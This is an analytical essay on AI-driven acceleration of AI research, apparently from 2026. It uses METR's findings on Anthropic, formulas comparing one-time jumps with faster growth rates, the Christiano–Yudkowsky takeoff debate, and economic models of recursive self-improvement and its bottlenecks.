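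On a strict reading, METR's central figures don't quite show that AI has doubled the pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI then multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. For AI to have doubled the pace with the same share of the increase, total progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is still within the range METR would not find surprising. The calculation also assumes that progress without AI would have kept at least its old pace. If it would have slowed because research was getting harder, AI is contributing more than a comparison with the past suggests, and it is closer to doubling the pace or has already done so.

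Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. He agreed with many of its conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his view, publishing the causes of the speedup would have harmed Anthropic commercially and shown other developers how to go faster. In the statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

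## When does a faster rate gain more than a one-time jump?

A faster rate, if it lasts, eventually gains more than any one-time jump. With the figures for Anthropic's models, that would take about six months, but it could take decades if the jump is large and the rate change is small. A jump may still reach a particular level of cost or capability sooner.

### How long a faster rate takes to overtake a jump

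Suppose one technology jumps ahead by J years of progress at the old rate and then continues at that rate. After t years, it has made J + t years of progress. A second technology doesn't jump but starts improving k times as fast, where k is the slope ratio, so after t years it has made kt years of progress. The second catches up when

kt = J + t, or t = J/(k − 1)

If the jump is worth ten years of progress at the old rate, a doubled rate catches up after ten years and a tripled rate after five. Twenty years after the change, the technology that jumped has made 30 years' worth of progress, compared with 40 at the doubled rate and 60 at the tripled rate. But a rate only 10% faster than the old one would take a century to catch up.

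Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the jump equalled 0.43 years of progress at that rate. With METR's slope ratio of 1.9, a faster trend starting on the same day would overtake the jump after 0.43/0.9 = 0.47 years, or just under six months. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio gives a range of about three to ten months. The title of *Over eight months of progress in two* implies a larger jump of about six months, but a trend 1.9 times as fast would still overtake it in less than seven months.

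The slope ratio matters more. Naam argues that AI has improved more slowly at real research work than at benchmarks. If the ratio for real work were 1.2 and the jump were just as large, the gain from the faster rate would take just over two years to overtake the gain from the jump.

For someone who benefits from better technology every year, the years before the two trends cross also count, and the jump is ahead in those years. If the benefit each year is proportional to the lead over the old trend, the jump's total benefit after t years is Jt and the faster rate's is (k − 1)t²/2. These totals are equal at t = 2J/(k − 1), which is twice as long as the faster rate takes to catch up with the jump.

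### Reaching a target

Suppose a target is D years away at the old rate. A one-time jump equal to J years of progress at that rate saves J years, or all D if it reaches the target at once. A rate k times as fast cuts the wait to D/k years, which saves D(1 − 1/k) years.

| Years to target at the old rate | Saved by a ten-year jump | Saved by a doubled rate | Saved by a tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
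| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 26.7 |

A faster rate saves more time than a one-time jump only when the target is far enough away. The two save the same amount when D = kJ/(k − 1), where D is the time to the target at the old rate, J is the time the jump saves, and k is the new rate divided by the old one. For a 10-year jump, D is 20 years if the rate doubles and 15 if it triples. With the Anthropic figures, the break-even target is about 11 months away at the old rate, or 12 points up the index. The index would therefore reach a danger threshold 8 points above the old trend sooner with the jump, and one 20 points above it sooner with the faster rate.

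### The time between two capability levels

Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from one capability level to another, such as from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A jump or rate change can bring both levels sooner without changing the time between them. In the table, the lower level is four years away at the old rate and the higher level is ten years away.

| Change | Years to lower level | Years to higher level | Time between them |
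|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Two-year jump now | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Two-year jump between the levels | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rate triples now | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2 |
| Rate triples at the lower level | 4 | 6 | 2 |

A jump before the trend reaches the lower level leaves less time to prepare but doesn't make takeoff faster. A jump between the two levels shortens takeoff by J years, while a rate change that lasts throughout takeoff divides its length by k. A temporary burst that ends before the trend reaches the lower level has the same effect as an early jump.

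According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Compressing five years into six months would require either progress at ten times the usual rate or a one-time jump of four and a half years. Takeoff would be equally short either way, but AI progress would continue at that pace afterwards only with the faster rate.

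Christiano defines a slow takeoff by world output instead of AI capability. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest, and points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on total output until it is about to transform the economy. For example, suppose the AI-driven part starts at 0.1% of output and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. World output then doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition.

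Suppose AI's part of the economy triples every year. If it first jumped ninefold, which is two years of growth, everything would happen about two years sooner and takeoff would still be slow. If it instead grew ninefold every year, it would double twice as often, and takeoff would be fast because output would double in a single year without first doubling over four. This simple calculation leaves out ways the rest of the economy could hold AI back, but it shows that a rate change can turn a slow takeoff into a fast one when a jump of similar size doesn't.

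### Three premises behind the case for accelerations

The argument that an acceleration matters more than a jump has three premises:

1. The new rate lasts.
2. Progress doesn't reach a ceiling before the faster trend overtakes the jump.
3. The period that matters is longer than J/(k − 1) years.

If all three are true, the conclusion follows from the formula. One reason to care about it is safety. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic writes that how quickly progress accelerates matters because "it determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase," in a statement quoted by Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

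A faster rate often doesn't last. If a technology improves at k times its old rate for B years and then returns to the old rate, it gains (k − 1)B years of progress in total, the same as from a one-time jump of that size. DNA sequencing improved at four times its old rate for four years and gained 3 × 4 = 12 years, but by 2022 its lead over the old trend had shrunk to about eight years.

AI could follow the same path. In one projection in *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for time horizons returns from 3.5 months to 7 by the end of 2026. The acceleration that began in early 2024 would then have put time horizons nearly three years ahead of the old trend, and that lead would stop growing. *METR Time Horizons* also suggests that 80% time horizons may already have returned to their earlier growth rate after o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

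Forecasters can allow for the risk that a faster rate will end without knowing when it will. If the faster rate has a 20% chance of ending each year, it lasts about five years on average. Doubling the rate would then gain about five years of progress at the old rate, half as much as a ten-year jump. In computing, where the growth rate has changed roughly every 20 years since 1945, doubling it would gain about 20 years.

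A limit on performance also limits how much a faster rate can gain, even if nothing else slows improvement. The typical LED lamp is at most about 32 years from its physical limit at the 20th-century rate of improvement. If that rate doubled, lamps would overtake a one-time jump worth ten years of progress after ten years and reach the limit after 16. With the jump, they would reach the limit after 22 years, so the faster rate would be ahead for only 12 years. If the limit were less than 20 years away at the old rate, the faster rate would never be ahead.

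AI has no comparable known limit, but developers could run short of data or computing power. In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. At a ratio of 1.9, the faster rate would overtake the Mythos Preview jump in half that time. But METR isn't confident in its finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

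Whether the period is long enough depends on the decision. Six months is short for a government planning a decade of AI policy, but long for a company deciding whether its next model needs stronger security. Over a longer period, the faster rate has more time to overtake the jump, but the faster growth is also more likely to end or reach a ceiling. The case for accelerations is therefore strongest over periods a few times longer than J/(k − 1), and weakens over very long ones.

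The formulas also assume that a jump lasts, but some don't. By Grace's account, nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after about a month and had no working successor for eight years. Grace calculates that large, clear jumps supplied an average of only 16% of progress, on a logarithmic scale, across AI Impacts' trends. The share for ordinary technologies is probably lower, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. The other 84% includes steady growth at unchanged rates, so it doesn't show how much rate changes contributed.

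### When a jump matters more

A jump can give one developer a lead before its competitors have time to react. With the Anthropic figures, a jump gives a five-month lead on the first day, while a faster rate takes almost six months to build the same lead. If competitors copied the new methods after three months, the lead from the faster rate would never exceed three months.

Leads that last for years probably depend more on growth rates than on one-time jumps. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI passed its competitors because its progress accelerated in 2024, and Anthropic was able to catch up because its own progress accelerated in late 2025.

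A jump can also carry a technology past a threshold where its growth rate changes. Suppose progress becomes three times as fast above a certain level. A one-year jump just below that level brings the faster progress forward by a year. Once the trends with and without the jump have both passed the threshold, the lead is three years of progress at the original rate. In general, if progress becomes k times as fast, a lead of J years at the original rate grows to kJ years.

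Anthropic may have crossed such a threshold with Mythos Preview. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's chart with both a jump and a smaller rate change, and suspects that Anthropic sped up partly by using the model internally. If so, the jump caused some of the later acceleration, and comparing their sizes would understate the jump's importance. The chart alone can't show this, because hiring or new training methods could have produced the same pattern.

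Perhaps the most serious problem with a jump is that it comes without warning. It is easy to detect, but only after it has happened. If the rate of progress doubles instead, the technology takes ten years to get ten years ahead of the old trend. That leaves time to respond, although some of it may pass before anyone is sure the rate has changed.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on early warnings

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that people will usually build a slightly worse version of something before the best one, because the worse version is easier to build. AI slightly less capable than superintelligence would already transform the world, so its effects should be obvious before superintelligence arrives. He expects AI to raise annual economic growth to about 50% before growth reaches 100%, probably with years in between. His "slow" takeoff would therefore still be very fast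 by historical standards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through this essay passage by passage in a 2021 discussion that he and Christiano published. He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors but doubts that they give useful warning. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it was able to do so. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the world.

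Christiano responds that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will be trying to make AI useful, and progress tends to be smoother on whatever people are trying to improve. AI Impacts' cases offer some support, because jumps were much more common in features such as ship size than in overall performance. Yudkowsky replies that this only explains away a counterexample, without showing how AI's abilities will depend on the effort that goes into them. He adds that human evolution suggests a small change in design can sometimes add many abilities at once.

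Yudkowsky also thinks that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from having much effect on economic growth until it is powerful enough to get around them. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. On this view, steady improvement in capability could have a sudden effect on the world, with little warning from economic output beforehand. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano is certain, and Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

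### Is a faster method a break in the trend?

A reader of the debate argued that discovering a faster way to make progress is itself a discontinuity. Breeders made horses faster for centuries, but cars improved much more quickly, so progress in transport sped up when people switched. This change fits the definition of discontinuity in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, which includes sudden changes in the growth rate.

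Christiano agrees that this happens often, but doesn't think it makes a fast takeoff likely. A faster-improving method usually starts worse than the old one, and people can watch it catch up. If it starts G years behind and improves k times as fast, it catches up after G/(k − 1) years, by the same formula as before. From then on the record improves faster, but it doesn't jump. The reader replied that a method attracts little investment while its early version is poor, so it could improve very quickly once people notice it and switch.

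Sometimes a new method can't compete until it passes a threshold. If it passes the threshold s years after catching up with the old method, it enters the record with a jump of (k − 1)s years. Grace describes a case like this in transatlantic travel. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could fly at about 30 mph, only six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners, but it couldn't cross an ocean. The first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

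Intercontinental missiles had an even sharper threshold. They coast for most of their flight, so a missile has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, by Grace's rough calculation. Any missile that could cross it would therefore break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks people could have predicted this jump by noticing that rockets were improving faster than planes. Thresholds like these may also help explain why jumps and rate changes so often coincide in AI Impacts' data.

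Reasoning models fit Christiano's pattern fairly well. They started with at most a small advantage, and most of their later lead on Epoch AI's index came from faster improvement. But o1-preview was already useful when OpenAI released it, so outsiders could watch the new method improve. Outsiders would get much less warning from a method that was useless until it passed a threshold, or from one that a developer used only internally.

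## Does AI-driven acceleration last, fade or feed on itself?

METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI, so how long it lasts depends on how much each new model helps researchers build the next one. This help could speed up progress temporarily, lead to a new steady rate, or make progress keep accelerating. In a rough 2026 calibration, the feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating, but a different estimate of one input could reverse that result.

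### Level effects and growth effects

Economists say that a change has a level effect if it raises output but eventually leaves the growth rate where it was, and a growth effect if the growth rate changes for good. Doubling the number of researchers could have either effect, depending on whether research gets harder as it advances. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, it does get harder, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply that model to AI. A simplified version of the equation is

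growth rate of software = k × R ÷ S^(1/r)

S is software efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. R is research effort and k is a constant. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of S makes the next 1% improvement twice as hard if r is 1, and four times as hard if r is 0.5.

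Software can therefore grow steadily only if research effort keeps growing, and it then grows r times as fast as effort. (Jones also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. That changes how quickly things happen but not which of the outcomes below occurs.)

A high r isn't enough for a technology to speed itself up. For the chips that Bloom and colleagues studied, r was about 5, but better chips didn't add researchers in proportion, and Moore's law stayed steady. AI could be different because better software lets the same computers do more research.

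### Three outcomes from one equation

Suppose research effort has been doubling every year and AI then permanently makes it four times as large as it would otherwise have been. Progress is four times as fast at first, but improvements soon become harder as software advances. The growth rate returns to normal once software is m^r times its old trend, where m is the one-time multiplier on effort. If r is 0.6, that is 4^0.6, or about 2.3 times. This level effect is worth two years of progress at the old rate whatever r is, because effort would have quadrupled in two years anyway.

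Now suppose AI systems do the research, and effort is proportional to compute multiplied by software efficiency. If compute grows at a rate c and software at a rate g, effort grows at c + g. Software grows r times as fast as effort, so

g = r(c + g), which gives g = c × r/(1 − r)

With r at 0.6 and compute doubling every year, software growth settles at 1.5 doublings a year. Before AI took over, it was 0.6 doublings a year, so the slope ratio is 2.5. This is a growth effect, but it depends on compute growth, and software would grow half as fast if compute did.

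If r is above 1, progress never settles into a steady rate. With r at 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last, even if compute stops growing. If compute keeps doubling every year, the equation reaches infinity after 2.6 years. In practice, something would limit progress before then.

The table gives the growth rate of software as a multiple of its old rate in each example.

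| Years after the change | Effort quadruples once | Effort follows software, r = 0.6 | Effort follows software, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | Past the limit |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | Past the limit |

After one year, the first two growth rates are 1.6 and 1.4 times the old one. One speedup is fading and the other is still building, but they would look similar to anyone who had only that year's figures. For the same reason, METR's slope ratio of 1.9 is compatible with all three outcomes.

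### How strong is the feedback?

Tom Davidson, whose work introduced many AI researchers to r, calls the outcome with r above 1 a software singularity. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a sceptical essay, quotes his description of the alternative, a "software fizzle", in which each doubling takes longer than the last unless physical computing power keeps growing. His description leaves room for fast progress without a singularity.

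In their 2025 work on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Davidson tried to specify how human researchers, AI and experiments combine to produce better software. Cunningham and colleagues object that the form of this relationship isn't obvious, because it depends on how much more a smarter researcher can discover and on how AI differs from people, both of which are poorly understood. They prefer to measure directly how much research effort rises when a model becomes slightly more capable.

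Their calculation uses the ECI. Models trained with 2.7 times as much compute have scored about 6.5 points higher, so one point is worth roughly 15% more compute or 15% better software. They estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. Gaining one point through better software therefore makes further research about 15% harder. If the improved model raises research effort by more than 15%, progress speeds up without extra staff or compute. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research more than 15% more productive for progress to speed up.

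The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported was real, productivity rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though they call the estimate very rough and think the staff's figure is probably too high.

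The threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for four of those estimates, assuming in each case that research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
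| 3× | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | All stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | All stages of training, a later estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

With the last estimate, 9% a point would be enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. That estimate may reflect a period when research effort was also growing faster, which would lower r again. But the main result depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

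The 9% average could also hide a recent increase. If all of the gain had come in the last eight of those 16 points, productivity would have risen by 19% a point during those eight. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, a sign that researchers had started to find the models much more useful. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported in October was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. If that doubling took three to five months at the company's recent pace of about 26 points a year, reported productivity rose by 7% to 11% a point. These polls are informal and can't show that the feedback is below the threshold, but they are not evidence that it is far above it.

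### Why individual gains shrink on the way to the laboratory

These figures probably overstate the feedback, because coding is only part of a researcher's work and research also needs compute. In a July note, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its engineers were merging eight times as much code. If coding was half of a researcher's work and the other half did not speed up, a standard economic formula gives a gain of about 2.8 times (8^0.5). This assumes that each line of new code is as useful as a line of the old. If half of the new code were padding, the gain would be 2 times.

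Ryan Greenblatt's method takes the calculation from the researcher to the company. In Redwood Research's article on the fourfold claim, he assumes that

speed of software research = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

He also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better software and the rest from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly speed up. Applying this to METR's figure gives the following.

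| What speeds up | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 |
| Each researcher's total output | 2.8 |
| Software research, with the same compute | 1.8 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5 |

An eightfold gain in code thus becomes a 50% gain in the pace of AI progress. The exponent is the most uncertain part of this estimate. Greenblatt thinks 0.3 and 0.7 are both somewhat plausible, and they would change the 50% gain to 20% or 70%. The estimate also depends on how much progress comes from software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates yearly growth at 4.5-fold for training compute, threefold for the efficiency of initial training and threefold for later improvements to trained models. On a logarithmic scale, software supplies 59% of the total, close to Greenblatt's assumption, or 42% if the later improvements are excluded.

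The formula also assumes that faster researchers can partly make up for limited compute, for example by designing better experiments, which may not be true. Suppose a project takes five days of coding and five days of waiting for results, and neither can replace the other. Coding four times as fast cuts the project from 10 days to 6.25, and even instant coding can't cut it below five. Cunningham and colleagues note that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers' work can substitute for compute, but got inconclusive results. This is probably the most important open question about compute bottlenecks, because a formula that fits today's modest gains could fail badly once AI does a hundred times as much research.

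Surveys are also hard to interpret because "four times as productive" can mean several things. An employee may mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. But some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick, so losing AI would cut the employee's useful output by less than three-quarters. Greenblatt instead asks how much faster everyone would have to work to make up for having no AI. His own guess for Anthropic with Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times, which by his formula would make AI progress about 18% faster.

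Even a large gain for the whole company has only a level effect unless each new model raises research effort again.

### What could make the acceleration fade

AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce what they call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes that step 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units of compute to 50.5. Software has become almost twice as efficient, but further work on the second step can save at most another 0.5 units. Some techniques also have a limit on how much they can improve efficiency. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

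A similar limit applies to what models learn. Progress could accelerate on tasks that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, and this might be enough to keep improving training methods. But abilities that depend on scarce data or judgement could keep improving at the old pace. A company's benchmark scores would then overstate the effect on the rest of the economy.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that AI will become central to AI development, but that adding more agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition and waste. He expects progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential in retrospect. He argues from experience and doesn't estimate r, so it is hard to say how much waste would be enough to keep progress from accelerating.

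Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's internal tasks between June and October 2026, which would fit a one-time jump. If the feedback were already strong, those months should have been among the fastest. But new models reach researchers in steps, so a few slow months at one company are weak evidence about the growth rate over several years.

METR, however, found that no bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data seemed likely to stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, although it isn't confident in this finding. In the report that thezvi quotes, METR concludes from it that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. The finding makes an early end to the acceleration less likely, but it doesn't rule out diminishing returns that gradually slow progress. Software can keep improving for years in all three of the outcomes above.

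The economy could also provide feedback that a single laboratory doesn't, since more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop and the effects of research in one industry on another. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Much of the argument depends on that condition, and people who expect bottlenecks think the remaining tasks will be automated slowly.

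Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discuss these objections in a note for METR (2026). They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. Their calibration is a reason to doubt that the feedback was self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence about 2027, because each new model's effect on research appears to be growing.

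### Measurements that would separate the outcomes

The most useful measurement would be how much each new model adds to research effort, tracked over several generations of models. If the gain shrinks towards zero, AI has given research a one-time boost. If it stays steady, researchers can compare it with the threshold. A company could estimate the gain by randomly assigning teams either the newest model or the previous one, then comparing their research results rather than their lines of code.

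Such trials are getting harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that its trial of AI tools for software developers was systematically missing the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, so its estimate of the benefit was probably too low. This might be less of a problem in a trial that compares two models than in one that takes AI away.

Estimating r requires the growth rates of both software efficiency and research effort. Effort should include the compute used to run AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that spending. Leaving it out could now cause a serious error. For example, if software efficiency grows ninefold a year while staff and experiments grow threefold, r appears to be 2. But if AI researchers make total effort grow ninefold too, r is 1.

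Companies could learn about compute bottlenecks by varying how many researchers and how much compute each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler method: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would add little, each limits the gains from the other. Outsiders can get a rough clue from compute prices. If software improves faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip becomes more valuable, and Todd thought in early 2026 that compute prices might already be rising. However, growing demand from ordinary customers would also raise prices.

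The time between model generations also matters. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the strength of the feedback from the delay before a better model makes research more productive. Suppose each model raises research effort by 20%. Effort roughly doubles in a year if a new model arrives every three months, but rises by only 20% if one arrives each year. A company that shortened the cycle once would therefore speed up even if the gain per model stayed the same.

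The clearest evidence would come from a period when a company's compute and staff stopped growing but its use of AI kept growing. If effort rose in proportion to software efficiency during that period, each doubling of efficiency would take about 60% longer than the last with r at 0.6, and less time than the last with r at 1.2.
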